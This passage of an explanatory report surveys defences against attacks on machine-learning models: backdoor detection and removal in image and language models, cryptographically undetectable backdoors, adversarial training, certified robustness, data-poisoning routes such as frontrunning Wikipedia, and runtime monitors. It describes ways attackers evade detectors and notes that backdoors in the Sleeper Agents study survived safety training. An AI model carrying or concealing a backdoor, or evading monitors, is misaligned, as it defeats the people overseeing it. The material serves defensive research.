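Trigger inversion uses the attacker's mathematics to look for the trigger. The analyst picks a label, t, that an attacker might have wanted, and searches for the smallest change that makes the model give this label to ordinary images. A standard version, introduced in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), adjusts a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern p, which sets what to replace it with. The search minimises

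E[ J( f( (1 − m)·x + m·p ), t ) ] + λ‖m‖

The symbols f, J, E and λ mean the same as in the formula for the stop-sign stickers. The first term is small when the model gives the label t to images x that carry the patch, and the second is small when the patch is small. The analyst repeats the search for every label. Most labels need a large patch, which in effect covers one object with another. If one label needs only a few pixels, the model may well have a backdoor, and the patch shows roughly what the trigger looks like. Weight analysis doesn't show the trigger and gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor.

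The search can be very slow. For a model that locates several objects in a picture, the analyst has to consider many combinations of object, position and label. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, but TrojAI allowed only ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few hundred seconds by following up only the most promising candidates.

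Text adds another difficulty, because the search works by small adjustments and there is nothing halfway between two words. PICCOLO, a method from the same team, represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those. Words that end up with high probabilities are candidates for the trigger. The method then checks whether the model is abnormally sensitive to any of the candidates, so it doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. It achieved a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 in tests on 3,839 models.

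For large language models, the team developed BAIT, which looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed text learns to predict each word of it with near certainty from the words before. A model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would likewise complete "mercury" with the other two words. BAIT adds each token of the vocabulary in turn to a set of ordinary prompts and follows the most probable continuations. If one of them stays almost certain for a whole sentence, whatever the prompt, it is probably the attacker's text. BAIT ranked every model correctly in TrojAI's first round with large language models, although the hidden test set contained only 12 models. It would probably have more trouble with the advertising backdoor, which has no fixed text to find.

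The table gives the highest ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in some of the rounds.

| Models examined | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign recognition, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object location, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object location, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | none listed |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
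| Network traffic analysis, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | none listed | 1.00 |

In the first round on object location, in August 2022, the models had two designs and were trained on a single dataset, so a classifier could learn from their weights what a normal model looked like. In the second, in February 2023, the models were trained on several datasets, and weight analysis did much worse, while trigger inversion still did well. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. However, it works best when the trigger is small and always looks the same. Researchers in the programme also built an attack, GRASP, that evades trigger inversion by changing how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger. Both weight analysis and trigger inversion needed substantial rework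 for each new type of model.

### Weaker triggers and language models

A defender can also watch for the moment when a backdoor becomes active. TrojAI's evaluators tested this on 40 language models with known triggers. They recorded the activations after each layer for inputs that set off the backdoor and for inputs that did not, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, w. The detector, a simple linear probe, scores a new input with activations h as the product w·h.

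The evaluators scored each backdoor at the layer where the probe worked best. The mean ROC-AUC, which here compares inputs rather than whole models, was 0.935. The median was higher, at 0.993, because the backdoors fell into two groups. The mean was 0.998 when the training examples placed the attacker's text directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when they placed it at a random point after the trigger. Performance levelled off after about the fourth of 32 layers, so a probe could raise an alarm before the model writes any text.

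The evaluators needed the trigger to train each probe, so these figures measure how well a defender could catch uses of a known backdoor, not how well they could find an unknown one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which probes trained on generic pairs of texts, without the trigger, still scored above 0.99 on models with deliberately planted backdoors. Detection also depends on the type of trigger. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), every method tested scored above 0.94 on a simple, well-learned trigger, but the methods that read internal activations had more difficulty with a trigger that depended on context.

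TrojAI's round for large language models included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. An attacker may accept a lower rate, since a backdoor that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The evaluators therefore collected 12 models in which every trigger fell short of 95%, and tested them with four detectors that had achieved perfect scores in the official test. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In the question-answering round, however, much weaker backdoors reduced the detectors' ROC-AUC by less than 0.05 in the median case. So a low success rate does not always hide a backdoor, but a detector's perfect score on strong backdoors is little evidence of how well it will detect weaker ones.

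Several methods from 2026 try to find unknown backdoors in language models. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, works without being given the trigger or the attacker's text. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it found 36 of 41 backdoors with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. In tests on six models trained to write insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most cases. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that different backdoors activate overlapping internal features, and that a detector trained on one backdoor also worked on unfamiliar ones in other models. This would help because there are few example backdoors to train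 detectors on.

Only one of these newer results includes a direct test against an attacker who knows the method. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, read part of the trigger from the weights of two small types of language model without running them, and named a correct token in all 14 ordinary cases. The adaptive attacker excluded the part of the model that the method examines from the backdoor training, then filled that part with, for example, random noise. The method then found no correct token in any of 16 cases, and the backdoor still worked every time in the eight models filled with noise.

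### Backdoors that nobody planted

Detectors sometimes flag models that nobody has tampered with. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and a patch of grass then works much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these accidental weaknesses "natural" trojans. In nine of TrojAI's first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models caused false alarms in at least half of the teams' best detectors. The evaluators suspected natural trojans but did not establish that each of these models had one.

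To see how common such weaknesses are, the evaluators ran their own search for small patches that would fool traffic-sign models. On the backdoored models, the search often rediscovered the planted trigger. Among the patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a type of sign with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger. After the evaluators removed these cases, clean and backdoored models were about equally easy to fool. The remaining patches were less reliable than planted triggers, which nearly always worked. A defender could use that difference to tell planted triggers from other patches, unless the attacker deliberately planted a weak backdoor.

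Ex-Ray, another method from the Purdue team, compares the features a suspected trigger changes inside the network with those that normally distinguish the two labels. Suppose a face-recognition model tells Alex from Brian only by the nose. If a patch makes the model mistake Alex for Brian by changing the nose features, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural, because the model needs those features to tell the two apart. A patch that works through unrelated features is more likely to be a planted trigger. Adding this check improved the accuracy of existing scanners by 2% to 41%.

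A natural trojan is a false alarm for an investigator because it isn't evidence of sabotage. It is still a problem for the buyer, since an attacker who finds the weakness may be able to exploit it.

### Removing a backdoor

Discarding an expensive model because of an uncertain alarm is unattractive, so TrojAI also tested ways to make a suspect model safe to use. The research institute SRI International tried rejecting inputs that contain a trigger. It trained a network to compare the model's activations for a new image with those for 300 reference images and refuse anything suspicious. On traffic-sign models with backdoors, attacks still succeeded 20% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 84%. A version that corrected the activations instead of refusing the image reduced attack success to 7% and raised accuracy on clean images to 96%. But SRI trained its network on 144 backdoored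 models, and a defender facing a new kind of attack may have no such examples.

Defenders can also clean every input before the model processes it. Many visual triggers have sharp edges and fine detail, so a team at Boston University blurred the images slightly or filtered out the fine detail. Defenders can do this without knowing the trigger, but it is unlikely to help against a trigger that tints the whole picture, and blurring has no direct equivalent for text.

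The most ambitious option is to correct the model itself. Engineers can fine-tune it on clean data, delete neurons that seem to be part of the backdoor, or train a new model to reproduce its normal answers. Selective Amnesia, a method from one of TrojAI's teams, first trains the model on randomly labelled data until both its ability to do its original task and the backdoor are gone. It then retrains the model on that task with a small set of correctly labelled examples.

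TrojAI scored these repairs with a measure called *fidelity*:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × P₁/P₀

A is the attack's success rate and P is the model's performance on ordinary tasks, with 0 marking values before the repair and 1 marking values after it. For clean models only the second factor counts, so a repair that damages a clean model lowers the score. On the December 2024 leaderboard for language models, which covered 21 hidden models, the best entry had an average fidelity of 0.52, compared with 0.45 for the example program that NIST supplied to the teams. After the best entry's repairs, attacks still succeeded 66% of the time. Another entry reduced the attack success rate to 41%, but its repaired models scored 25% on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four answer choices per question, which is no better than guessing.

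Reese and colleagues call complete removal unsolved because defenders can reduce the threat but still not be certain that the model is clean. TrojAI's evaluators could calculate the attack's success rate after a repair because they had planted the triggers. A defender who never found the trigger can't calculate that rate, and ordinary tests will give the same reassuring results as before the repair. The report also cites *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which backdoors that Hubinger and colleagues planted in language models survived standard safety training. Training on attacked examples sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

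Backdoors may also be hard to remove because they use parts of the model that normal behaviour depends on. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch to another language when a trigger appears. They identified the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in normal choice of language. The two lists had three to six heads in common, depending on the model, so deleting the shared heads could damage normal language ability. Parts that respond to a trigger may also have little effect on the output. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), many internal features reliably signalled a trigger, but removing them rarely stopped the switch, although removing certain features from the main stream of information between layers could stop it.

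*BackFlush* (2026) reports a much better repair than those on TrojAI's leaderboard. Its best version cut attack success from 95–99% to below 1% for several types of text trigger, and preserved the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The method also tests for backdoors, using the finding that a model that already has backdoors learns a new one more easily than a clean model does. As in TrojAI, the experimenters knew the triggers and could check the result.

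### Backdoors that no test can find

Better detectors may not be enough to find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how to build backdoors whose discovery would require breaking standard cryptography. Their first construction uses a digital signature, a string of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker gives the model a hidden check that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. The model gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid and its normal answer otherwise.

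The attacker can make small changes to almost any input so that it carries a valid signature. Nobody else can do this as long as the signature scheme is secure, so a tester with black-box access has no realistic chance of finding an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. A tester with white-box access might still notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

A second construction also hides the backdoor from white-box testers. It applies to a family of simpler learning methods that begin by computing random features of the data. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even someone who has all the weights and the training data cannot, in practice, distinguish the result from an honestly trained model. No detector that runs on a realistic amount of computing power can therefore work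 in general for such models.

The detectors found many of the backdoors in TrojAI, and these proofs do not show that the rest were impossible to find. The constructions also require control over how the model is built or trained, which someone who slips 250 documents into a training set does not have. The title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) reflects this distinction. The danger is greater when an organisation has its model trained by a supplier it cannot trust. Detection may fail in principle in that case, and in 2025 Goldwasser and three colleagues worked on removing a backdoor without detecting it first.

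## Training models to resist attack and proving that they do

A detector does not make the model behind it harder to fool, but a defender can also change the model itself so that it answers manipulated inputs correctly. The most successful method so far is *adversarial training*, in which engineers attack their own model during training and teach it the correct answers to the attacked inputs. This does not guarantee protection, because an untried attack may still work. *Certified robustness* is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input below a stated size will alter the model's answer, but it exists only for some types of change and usually reduces accuracy more and requires more computing power than adversarial training.

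### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make its error small on the training images as they are. Adversarial training makes the error small on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce within a set limit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as a minimum over a maximum, which in slightly simplified notation is

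min over θ of E[ max over δ of J( f(x + δ), y ) ], where no pixel value changes by more than ε

Here θ stands for the weights of the classifier f, x is a training image and y is its correct label. The attacker's change to the image is δ, and J is again the classifier's error, here measured against y. The inner maximum represents the attacker's search for the change that makes the error as large as possible. E averages that worst error over the training images, and the defender looks for the weights that keep this average small, which is the outer minimum. Each time the weights change, so does the worst δ, so engineers have to attack the model again at each training step.

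Suppose a training image shows a truck, and the limit ε is 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The training program first changes each pixel value by a random amount within that limit. It then computes whether raising or lowering each value would increase the model's error, and moves the value 2 steps in that direction. If the total change exceeds 8, the program cuts it back to 8. A pixel value of 120 might start at 123 after the random change, move to 125 and 127, and then stop at 128. After ten rounds of these moves, the program shows the altered image to the model with the correct label, "truck", and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

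Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with ten rounds of attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Adversarial training also needs far more images. Wu, Song and colleagues measured this in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs. A model trained only on the original photographs resisted a 40-round attack on 57% of test images. When 90% of the training images came from a set of 50 million made by an image generator, that figure rose to 74%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 77% to 94%.

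### How well the best models do

Without training to resist attacks, a model may have no defence against them. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), an ordinary face-recognition model labelled 96% of normal photographs correctly, but 0% when an attacker could change each pixel value by about 8 steps.

Researchers usually measure robustness with AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks. A model's *robust accuracy* is the share of test images it still labels correctly under all four attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by this figure. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) gave the leading models an extra step that suppresses small variations in their internal activations, which raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28%. These models still led when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard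 in July 2026, although the leaderboard's newest entries dated from 2024. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported a much higher robust accuracy than the leaderboard's best.

| Test and largest change per pixel value | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary accuracy of any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
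| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.8% | 75.0% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 91.0% |

The attack therefore turns about a fifth of the leading CIFAR-10 model's correct answers into wrong ones, with changes that people can hardly see. Models are much harder to defend on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object instead of ten. The robust accuracy figures are upper limits, since AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every model and an attack adapted to a particular model might succeed more often.

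Wang and colleagues got their result by scaling up the model and its training data. Their largest model has a billion weights, and they trained it on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To save computing, they used small images and a two-round attack for most of the training, then full-size images and a three-round attack for a short final stage. Training still took about 12 times as much computing as the previous best model, but without these shortcuts it would have taken about 250 times as much.

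Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that scale alone can solve the problem. They trained models of different sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted a curve to the results. The curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the methods of 2024, even matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. Their best model reached 74% and took just over 10²¹ calculations.

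Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself. In a small study, the team showed people altered images that had fooled its best model, and estimated that people would score only about 90% on the full test. In roughly one case in ten, the attack had changed the tiny picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. To get a perfect score, a model would have to give these pictures their original labels even though people no longer see what those labels describe.

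### Randomized smoothing

AutoAttack can expose a model's weaknesses but can't prove that the model is robust. Checking every image within a given distance of a photograph is usually impractical for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid this by proving a guarantee about a vote. They make many copies of an image, add different random noise to each, run an existing classifier on all of them, and return the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. It is much larger than the attacker's changes and masks them.

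The guarantee depends on how clear the vote is. If p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy receives the top label, no change smaller than R can alter the result of the vote, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

R is a straight-line distance, calculated by squaring the change to each pixel value, adding up the squares, and taking the square root. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If the noise has σ = 0.5 and the top label wins at least 90% of the time, R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

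The proof is based on the worst classifier that would fit the observed vote. The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the original image, and the classifier labels 90% of the cloud "truck" and the remaining 10% something else. An attacker who changes the image shifts the whole cloud. In the worst case, the other 10% all lies behind a flat boundary on the side the cloud moves towards. On a bell curve, the outermost 10% begins 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, which here is a distance of 0.64. As long as the centre moves less than that, it stays on the "truck" side along with more than half of the cloud, so "truck" still wins, however the classifier works inside.

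That example treats all the other labels as a single rival. If the defender also knows that no rival label gets more than a share q, the radius becomes

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) )

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.05, for example, the radius grows from 0.64 to about 0.73. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues first ran 100 noisy copies to pick the likely top label, then another 100,000 to find a lower bound for p. If 90,300 of the 100,000 receive that label, the bound is about 0.90. Because the bound comes from a random sample, the certificate can be wrong, but they set the chance of that at no more than 0.1%. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 agreed, the certified radius would be slightly less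 than 4σ.

On ImageNet, their best model for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49%. It labelled that share of test images correctly, with a guarantee that no change to the image within that radius would alter the label. Its ordinary accuracy was 67%. For a radius of 1.0 the figures were 37% and 57%, and for 3.0 they were 12% and 44%. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image.

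Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. At that speed, certifying every frame from a single camera at 30 frames per second would take 3,300 cards. Taking the vote without calculating a radius is much faster. With 100 copies and less noise, labelling an image took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65%, but the system gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can make small changes to an image that push the vote towards a tie, which may make the system unusable without producing a wrong label.

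The classifier has to recognise objects through heavy noise, which ordinary models do badly. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Later teams instead put a denoiser, often a diffusion model like those used in many image generators, in front of an existing classifier. The guarantee still holds, because the proof treats the denoiser and the classifier as one system. But when the denoiser misjudges the noise, the cleaned images contain errors that make them unlike those the classifier learned from. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for the noise that caused the most damaging errors of this kind and trained the classifier on the resulting images, a form of adversarial training. They report the best certified accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

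Some refinements add little. In a test on 250 ImageNet images, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) improved on an earlier diffusion method by two percentage points (five images) at a radius of 0, and by less at larger radii.

### What a radius means for a painted vehicle

A radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 brightness steps to one pixel value, 16 steps to each of 100 values, or 5 steps to each of 1,000 values. This guarantee may be useful against an attacker who alters a digital image on its way to the model and wants the change to go unnoticed.

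Repainting a vehicle changes the picture far more. Suppose the vehicle fills an area of 100 by 100 pixels in a photograph. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 30,000 values. If the new paint changes each value by 50 steps, the distance between the old and new pictures is 50/255 × √30,000, or about 34, which is 53 times the certified radius. The model may still recognise the vehicle, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

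The certificate also applies only to one image, not to the object in it. A small change in viewpoint, a passing cloud or mud on the door can change the pixels by much more than 0.64, even though a person sees the same vehicle. Each new frame therefore needs its own certificate.

A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right or that nobody has tampered with the image. The defender computes it for the image that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the attacker's change was smaller than the certified radius, the original image would have received the same label, but the defender can't tell from the certificate whether the change was that small.

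### Certificates against patches

A guarantee against patches covers any change within a limited area of the image, which is closer to what an attacker can do with a sticker. The National Academies committee considered certified robustness a promising area of research for the Air Force, although most methods had worked only in restrictive cases, reduced performance and often required "an inordinate amount of computation". It cited *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2022), by Salman and colleagues, as an example of progress.

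Their method also takes a vote, but it hides parts of the image instead of adding noise. The defender keeps a narrow vertical strip, blanks out the rest, and runs the classifier on the result to get a label. The defender repeats this across the image, moving the strip one pixel at a time. A small patch can affect only the strips that overlap it. In an image 224 pixels wide, with strips 20 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide touches 32 + 20 − 1 = 51 of the 224 strips. At worst, the patch moves all 51 votes from the correct label to the runner-up. This reduces the lead by 102 votes, so any larger lead is safe.

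Suppose "truck" gets 170 votes and "bus" gets 40. The worst possible patch would change the count to 119 and 91, and "truck" would still win. The defender does not need to know where the patch is or what it looks like, only that it is no wider than 32 pixels. Because the method tries every strip, its guarantee has none of the statistical uncertainty of guarantees based on random noise.

The classifier has to recognise a truck from a strip 20 pixels wide, which is difficult. Salman and colleagues found that vision transformers, which divide a picture into small squares and analyse how the squares relate, classify mostly blank images well. They report much higher certified accuracy than earlier methods, with no substantial loss of ordinary accuracy.

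A transformer can also skip the blank squares, which reduces the computation. If the squares are 16 pixels wide, a 20-pixel strip touches at most 3 of the 14 columns of squares, so all 224 votes take about as much work as 48 ordinary runs of the model. Moving the strip ten pixels at a time leaves 23 positions and cuts the work to about five ordinary runs, compared with 100,000 for the noise method and one for an unprotected model.

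The guarantee fails for large or scattered changes. A patch 100 pixels wide, as wide as the painted vehicle above, would touch 119 strips. The correct label would need a lead of more than 238 votes, but there are only 224. A guarantee for one patch also doesn't cover several separate stickers, like those on the 2017 stop sign, unless they all fit within a single area of the permitted size. A defender can calculate in advance how many strips a given set of stickers could touch, but each additional sticker raises the lead that the correct label needs.

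### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The National Academies committee found that performance often goes down as robustness improves, and that researchers did not understand this trade-off even on standard tests. Bunzel has since measured it for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench. He compared each with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10 models trained to resist a weaker attack, the average loss was 3.5 points. A few robust models did better than their ordinary counterparts, but by no more than 0.4 points.

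About half of these models had no published result for an ordinary version of the same design, so Bunzel used a close relative instead. When he left those models out, the average loss on CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points, and the results for the other tests changed little. The committee was therefore right about the direction of the effect, and the loss can be large for harder tasks.

Robust models also sacrifice less ordinary accuracy than they used to. In 2019, robust ImageNet models had an average ordinary accuracy of 63%, 25 points behind the best ordinary model. By 2024, the average was 77% and the gap had shrunk to about 14 points. Wang and colleagues found that more data and larger models improved both kinds of accuracy. From their smallest model to one of their largest, ordinary accuracy rose from 73.0% to 83.3%, and robust accuracy under a 20-round attack rose from 52.5% to 68.2%. The larger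 model took 77 times as much computing.

Giving up ordinary accuracy does not always make a model more robust. When Wu and colleagues raised the setting that controls how much weight training gives to attacked images from 3 to 6, ordinary accuracy fell from 94.4% to 93.1%, and robust accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.3% to 70.7%. Some researchers have argued that a trade-off is unavoidable in principle, and others that better definitions and training can remove it. The results so far suggest that a shortage of data accounts for a good part of the loss. A military team with only a few hundred pictures of a rare vehicle would struggle to make up that shortage unless it could generate realistic ones.

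### Attacks the defender did not train for

The committee also found that defences built for known attacks "are not effective for novel attacks". Wang and colleagues trained their model only against attackers who could change every pixel value by up to 4 steps, and its robust accuracy against those attacks was 71.0%. They then tested it against two types of pixel attack not used in training. It scored 70.4% when the changes were limited to a straight-line distance of 2 from the original image, but 46.7% when the limit was on the sum of all the changes, which allows large changes to a few pixels. The size of the drop depends partly on where the testers set each limit, but the model clearly did not resist every type of attack equally.

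Older models generalised less well. One from 2023 scored 48.9% against the attack it was trained against, 39.5% against the straight-line attack and 14.7% against the attack on the sum. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reports that small design changes, mainly to how the network first processes the picture, helped more against unfamiliar attacks than against the one used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten robust CIFAR-10 models and found that their accuracy was on average 23.5 percentage points lower in the worst case over several types of pixel change.

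Training gives real protection against moderate variations on a known attack, so the finding is too sweeping for those. It is more accurate for attacks that work differently. None of these tests included stickers, paint or printed instructions. In tests on language models, Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat a model trained to resist jailbreaks every time.

The committee recommended that Air Force red teams look for weaknesses, use what they find in adversarial training, and test the result. It also recommended research on attacks that experts can anticipate but nobody has yet seen. This work should steadily remove the easiest attacks, but the defender has to repeat it as attackers change their methods, and each round of training may weaken the model somewhere else. Finding out how well such defences work outside the laboratory requires field trials.

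### What a hardened model can reveal

The committee warned that too much adversarial training could also make a model more vulnerable to inversion, in which an attacker recovers training data from the model. This could reveal which attacks and training sets the defender had used. The attacker might need only limited access to the deployed system.

An adversary could learn which attacks a model was trained to resist without recovering any data. With a captured copy of the model, or enough queries, they could try several types of change to its inputs and compare the success rates. They would find that a model like Wang and colleagues' strongly resists small changes spread over the whole picture but is much less resistant to large changes in a few pixels. They could then infer what the defender had prepared for and choose a different attack. This risk is plausible but has not been demonstrated,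 and any test of a model's weaknesses reveals something similar, whether or not its developers used adversarial training.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy. Adversarially non-robust features do* offers some recent support for the warning about training data. It argues that a model reveals less about its training images when it relies on patterns that mean nothing to people, which also make it easy to fool. Consistent with this, several face-recognition models in the study with defences meant to protect the privacy of their training photographs had 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack when each pixel value could change by about 8 steps. Adversarial training pushes a model away from such patterns and towards features that people recognise, so an attacker who reconstructs its training images may get clearer pictures.

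## Limiting the damage when an attack gets through

Even strong defences let some attacks through. *AutoDojo* (2026) evaluated PIGuard, the strongest filter in Nasr and colleagues' tests of email assistants, on an assistant based on the language model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but newly generated attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attacks succeeds is 82%. Operators therefore also have to limit what a model can do after a successful attack, and be able to repair it quickly.

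### Restricting access

Most attackers need something from the defender, such as the model's weights, a large number of queries or a way into the training data. Ordinary computer security can deny them much of this. The National Academies committee called limits on access the first line of defence and recommended *zero trust* for all Air Force AI systems. Older networks tended to trust anyone already inside. Under zero trust, the defender assumes that an intruder may be inside and keeps checking every user, device and connection, according to *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, ExecutiveGov's October 2026 report on guidance from the National Security Agency (NSA).

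A person who labels images might be allowed to read the image store but not change the weights, and a drone's software might be allowed to run the model but not copy it. The operator can also limit how many queries each account makes. An evasion attack that takes 1,000 queries to perfect would take ten days at 100 queries a day, which gives the operator more time to notice.

The committee also wanted training and test data on a separate network from deployed systems. With the networks separated, an intruder who breaks into a drone's ground station can't reach the training images, and one who corrupts the images can't send a new model straight to the drones. But separation slows updates, and the committee acknowledged that it conflicts with retraining a model in near real time.

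Zero trust is much more useful against theft of weights and tampering with stored data than against evasion and prompt injection. An authenticated camera can deliver an unaltered picture of a vehicle whose paint fools the model, and a mail server can authenticate a message that contains hidden instructions. The committee thought that zero trust could cover "much, if not all" of the ways to attack an AI system, which is too optimistic for evasion and prompt injection.

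Zero trust will also take years to reach weapons. Resnick's *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (2025) set out a plan to have it on all the Pentagon's unclassified and secret IT networks before the end of the 2027 fiscal year, but guidance for weapons systems was still to come. The Pentagon's target for starting the rollout to weapons is 2030, according to UA.News' *Pentagon names 2030 as target for cyber protection of weapons*. The US Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) expressly leaves out how zero trust applies to AI systems.

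### Records of data and models

Access controls don't help if the data was bad when it arrived. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with US, Australian, New Zealand and British partners, recommends keeping a signed record of where all training data came from and who changed it. People can add entries to this record but can't alter old ones. It uses cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file. Before each training run, the developers check the database's certificate, and if the check fails, they abort the training and audit the data.

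Hashes work well against *split-view poisoning*. Some large image collections are only lists of web addresses, and some of those addresses have expired. An attacker can buy them and replace the pictures. The agencies estimate that buying enough addresses to poison a collection often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. If the curator published a hash of each original picture, anyone who downloads a replacement can detect the change and discard the picture.

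Hashes don't help against *frontrunning*, in which an attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before it publishes a scheduled copy. The official copy then includes the false text, so its hash is correct. By one estimate, an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way, far more than the 250 or so documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor. The agencies suggest copying pages in random order or freezing edits long enough for people to review them, though reviewers may miss subtle changes.

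A ledger can't show that data is trustworthy, but it makes recovery much faster. If investigators find a bad source, they can look up which models were trained on it. Without a ledger, every model trained since that source came into use is suspect. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires a similar record for AI-assisted programming. The record covers the models, versions and main datasets that teams use to generate or test software.

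### Independent sensors and fallback

A second sensor is most useful if it measures something different. Paint that fools a camera does little to hide the heat of an engine. How much protection the second sensor gives depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose that an attacker can fool any one sensor 30% of the time, whether by hiding a real vehicle or by passing off a decoy as one, and that the sensors fail independently:

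| Condition for reporting a vehicle | Attacker hides a real vehicle | Attacker passes off a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor detects it | 30% | 30% |
| Both of two sensors detect it | 51% | 9% |
| Either of two sensors detects it | 9% | 51% |
| At least two of three sensors detect it | 22% | 22% |

Requiring two sensors to agree makes it harder for an attacker to create a false target but easier to hide a real one. Requiring agreement is sensible before firing a weapon, but a detection by either sensor should be enough to warn troops about a vehicle. When the sensors disagree, a person can look at the pictures. Real sensors are not fully independent, because fog or a heavy tarpaulin can affect several at once.

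The agencies recommend a similar vote among several different models, so that models trained on clean data can outvote a poisoned one. The vote fails if all the models learned from the same poisoned data. An evasion attack built for one model may also work on the others, a property called transferability.

A *runtime monitor*, or watchdog, checks whether the model's outputs stay within limits that engineers set in advance, and takes control if they don't. For a drone, the limits might cover speed, altitude and permitted area. The monitor could then hand control to a simple autopilot that ignores the learned model and flies to a holding point. Engineers can test such a simple autopilot much more thoroughly than a neural network. The monitor doesn't need to recognise an attack to stop it, so it can catch one that nobody has seen before. However, it catches only outputs that break a limit, so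 it would miss an attack that makes the model label a truck as a bus. The National Academies committee wanted testers to simulate a backdoor attack that makes the model fail, and then check that the monitor detects the failure.

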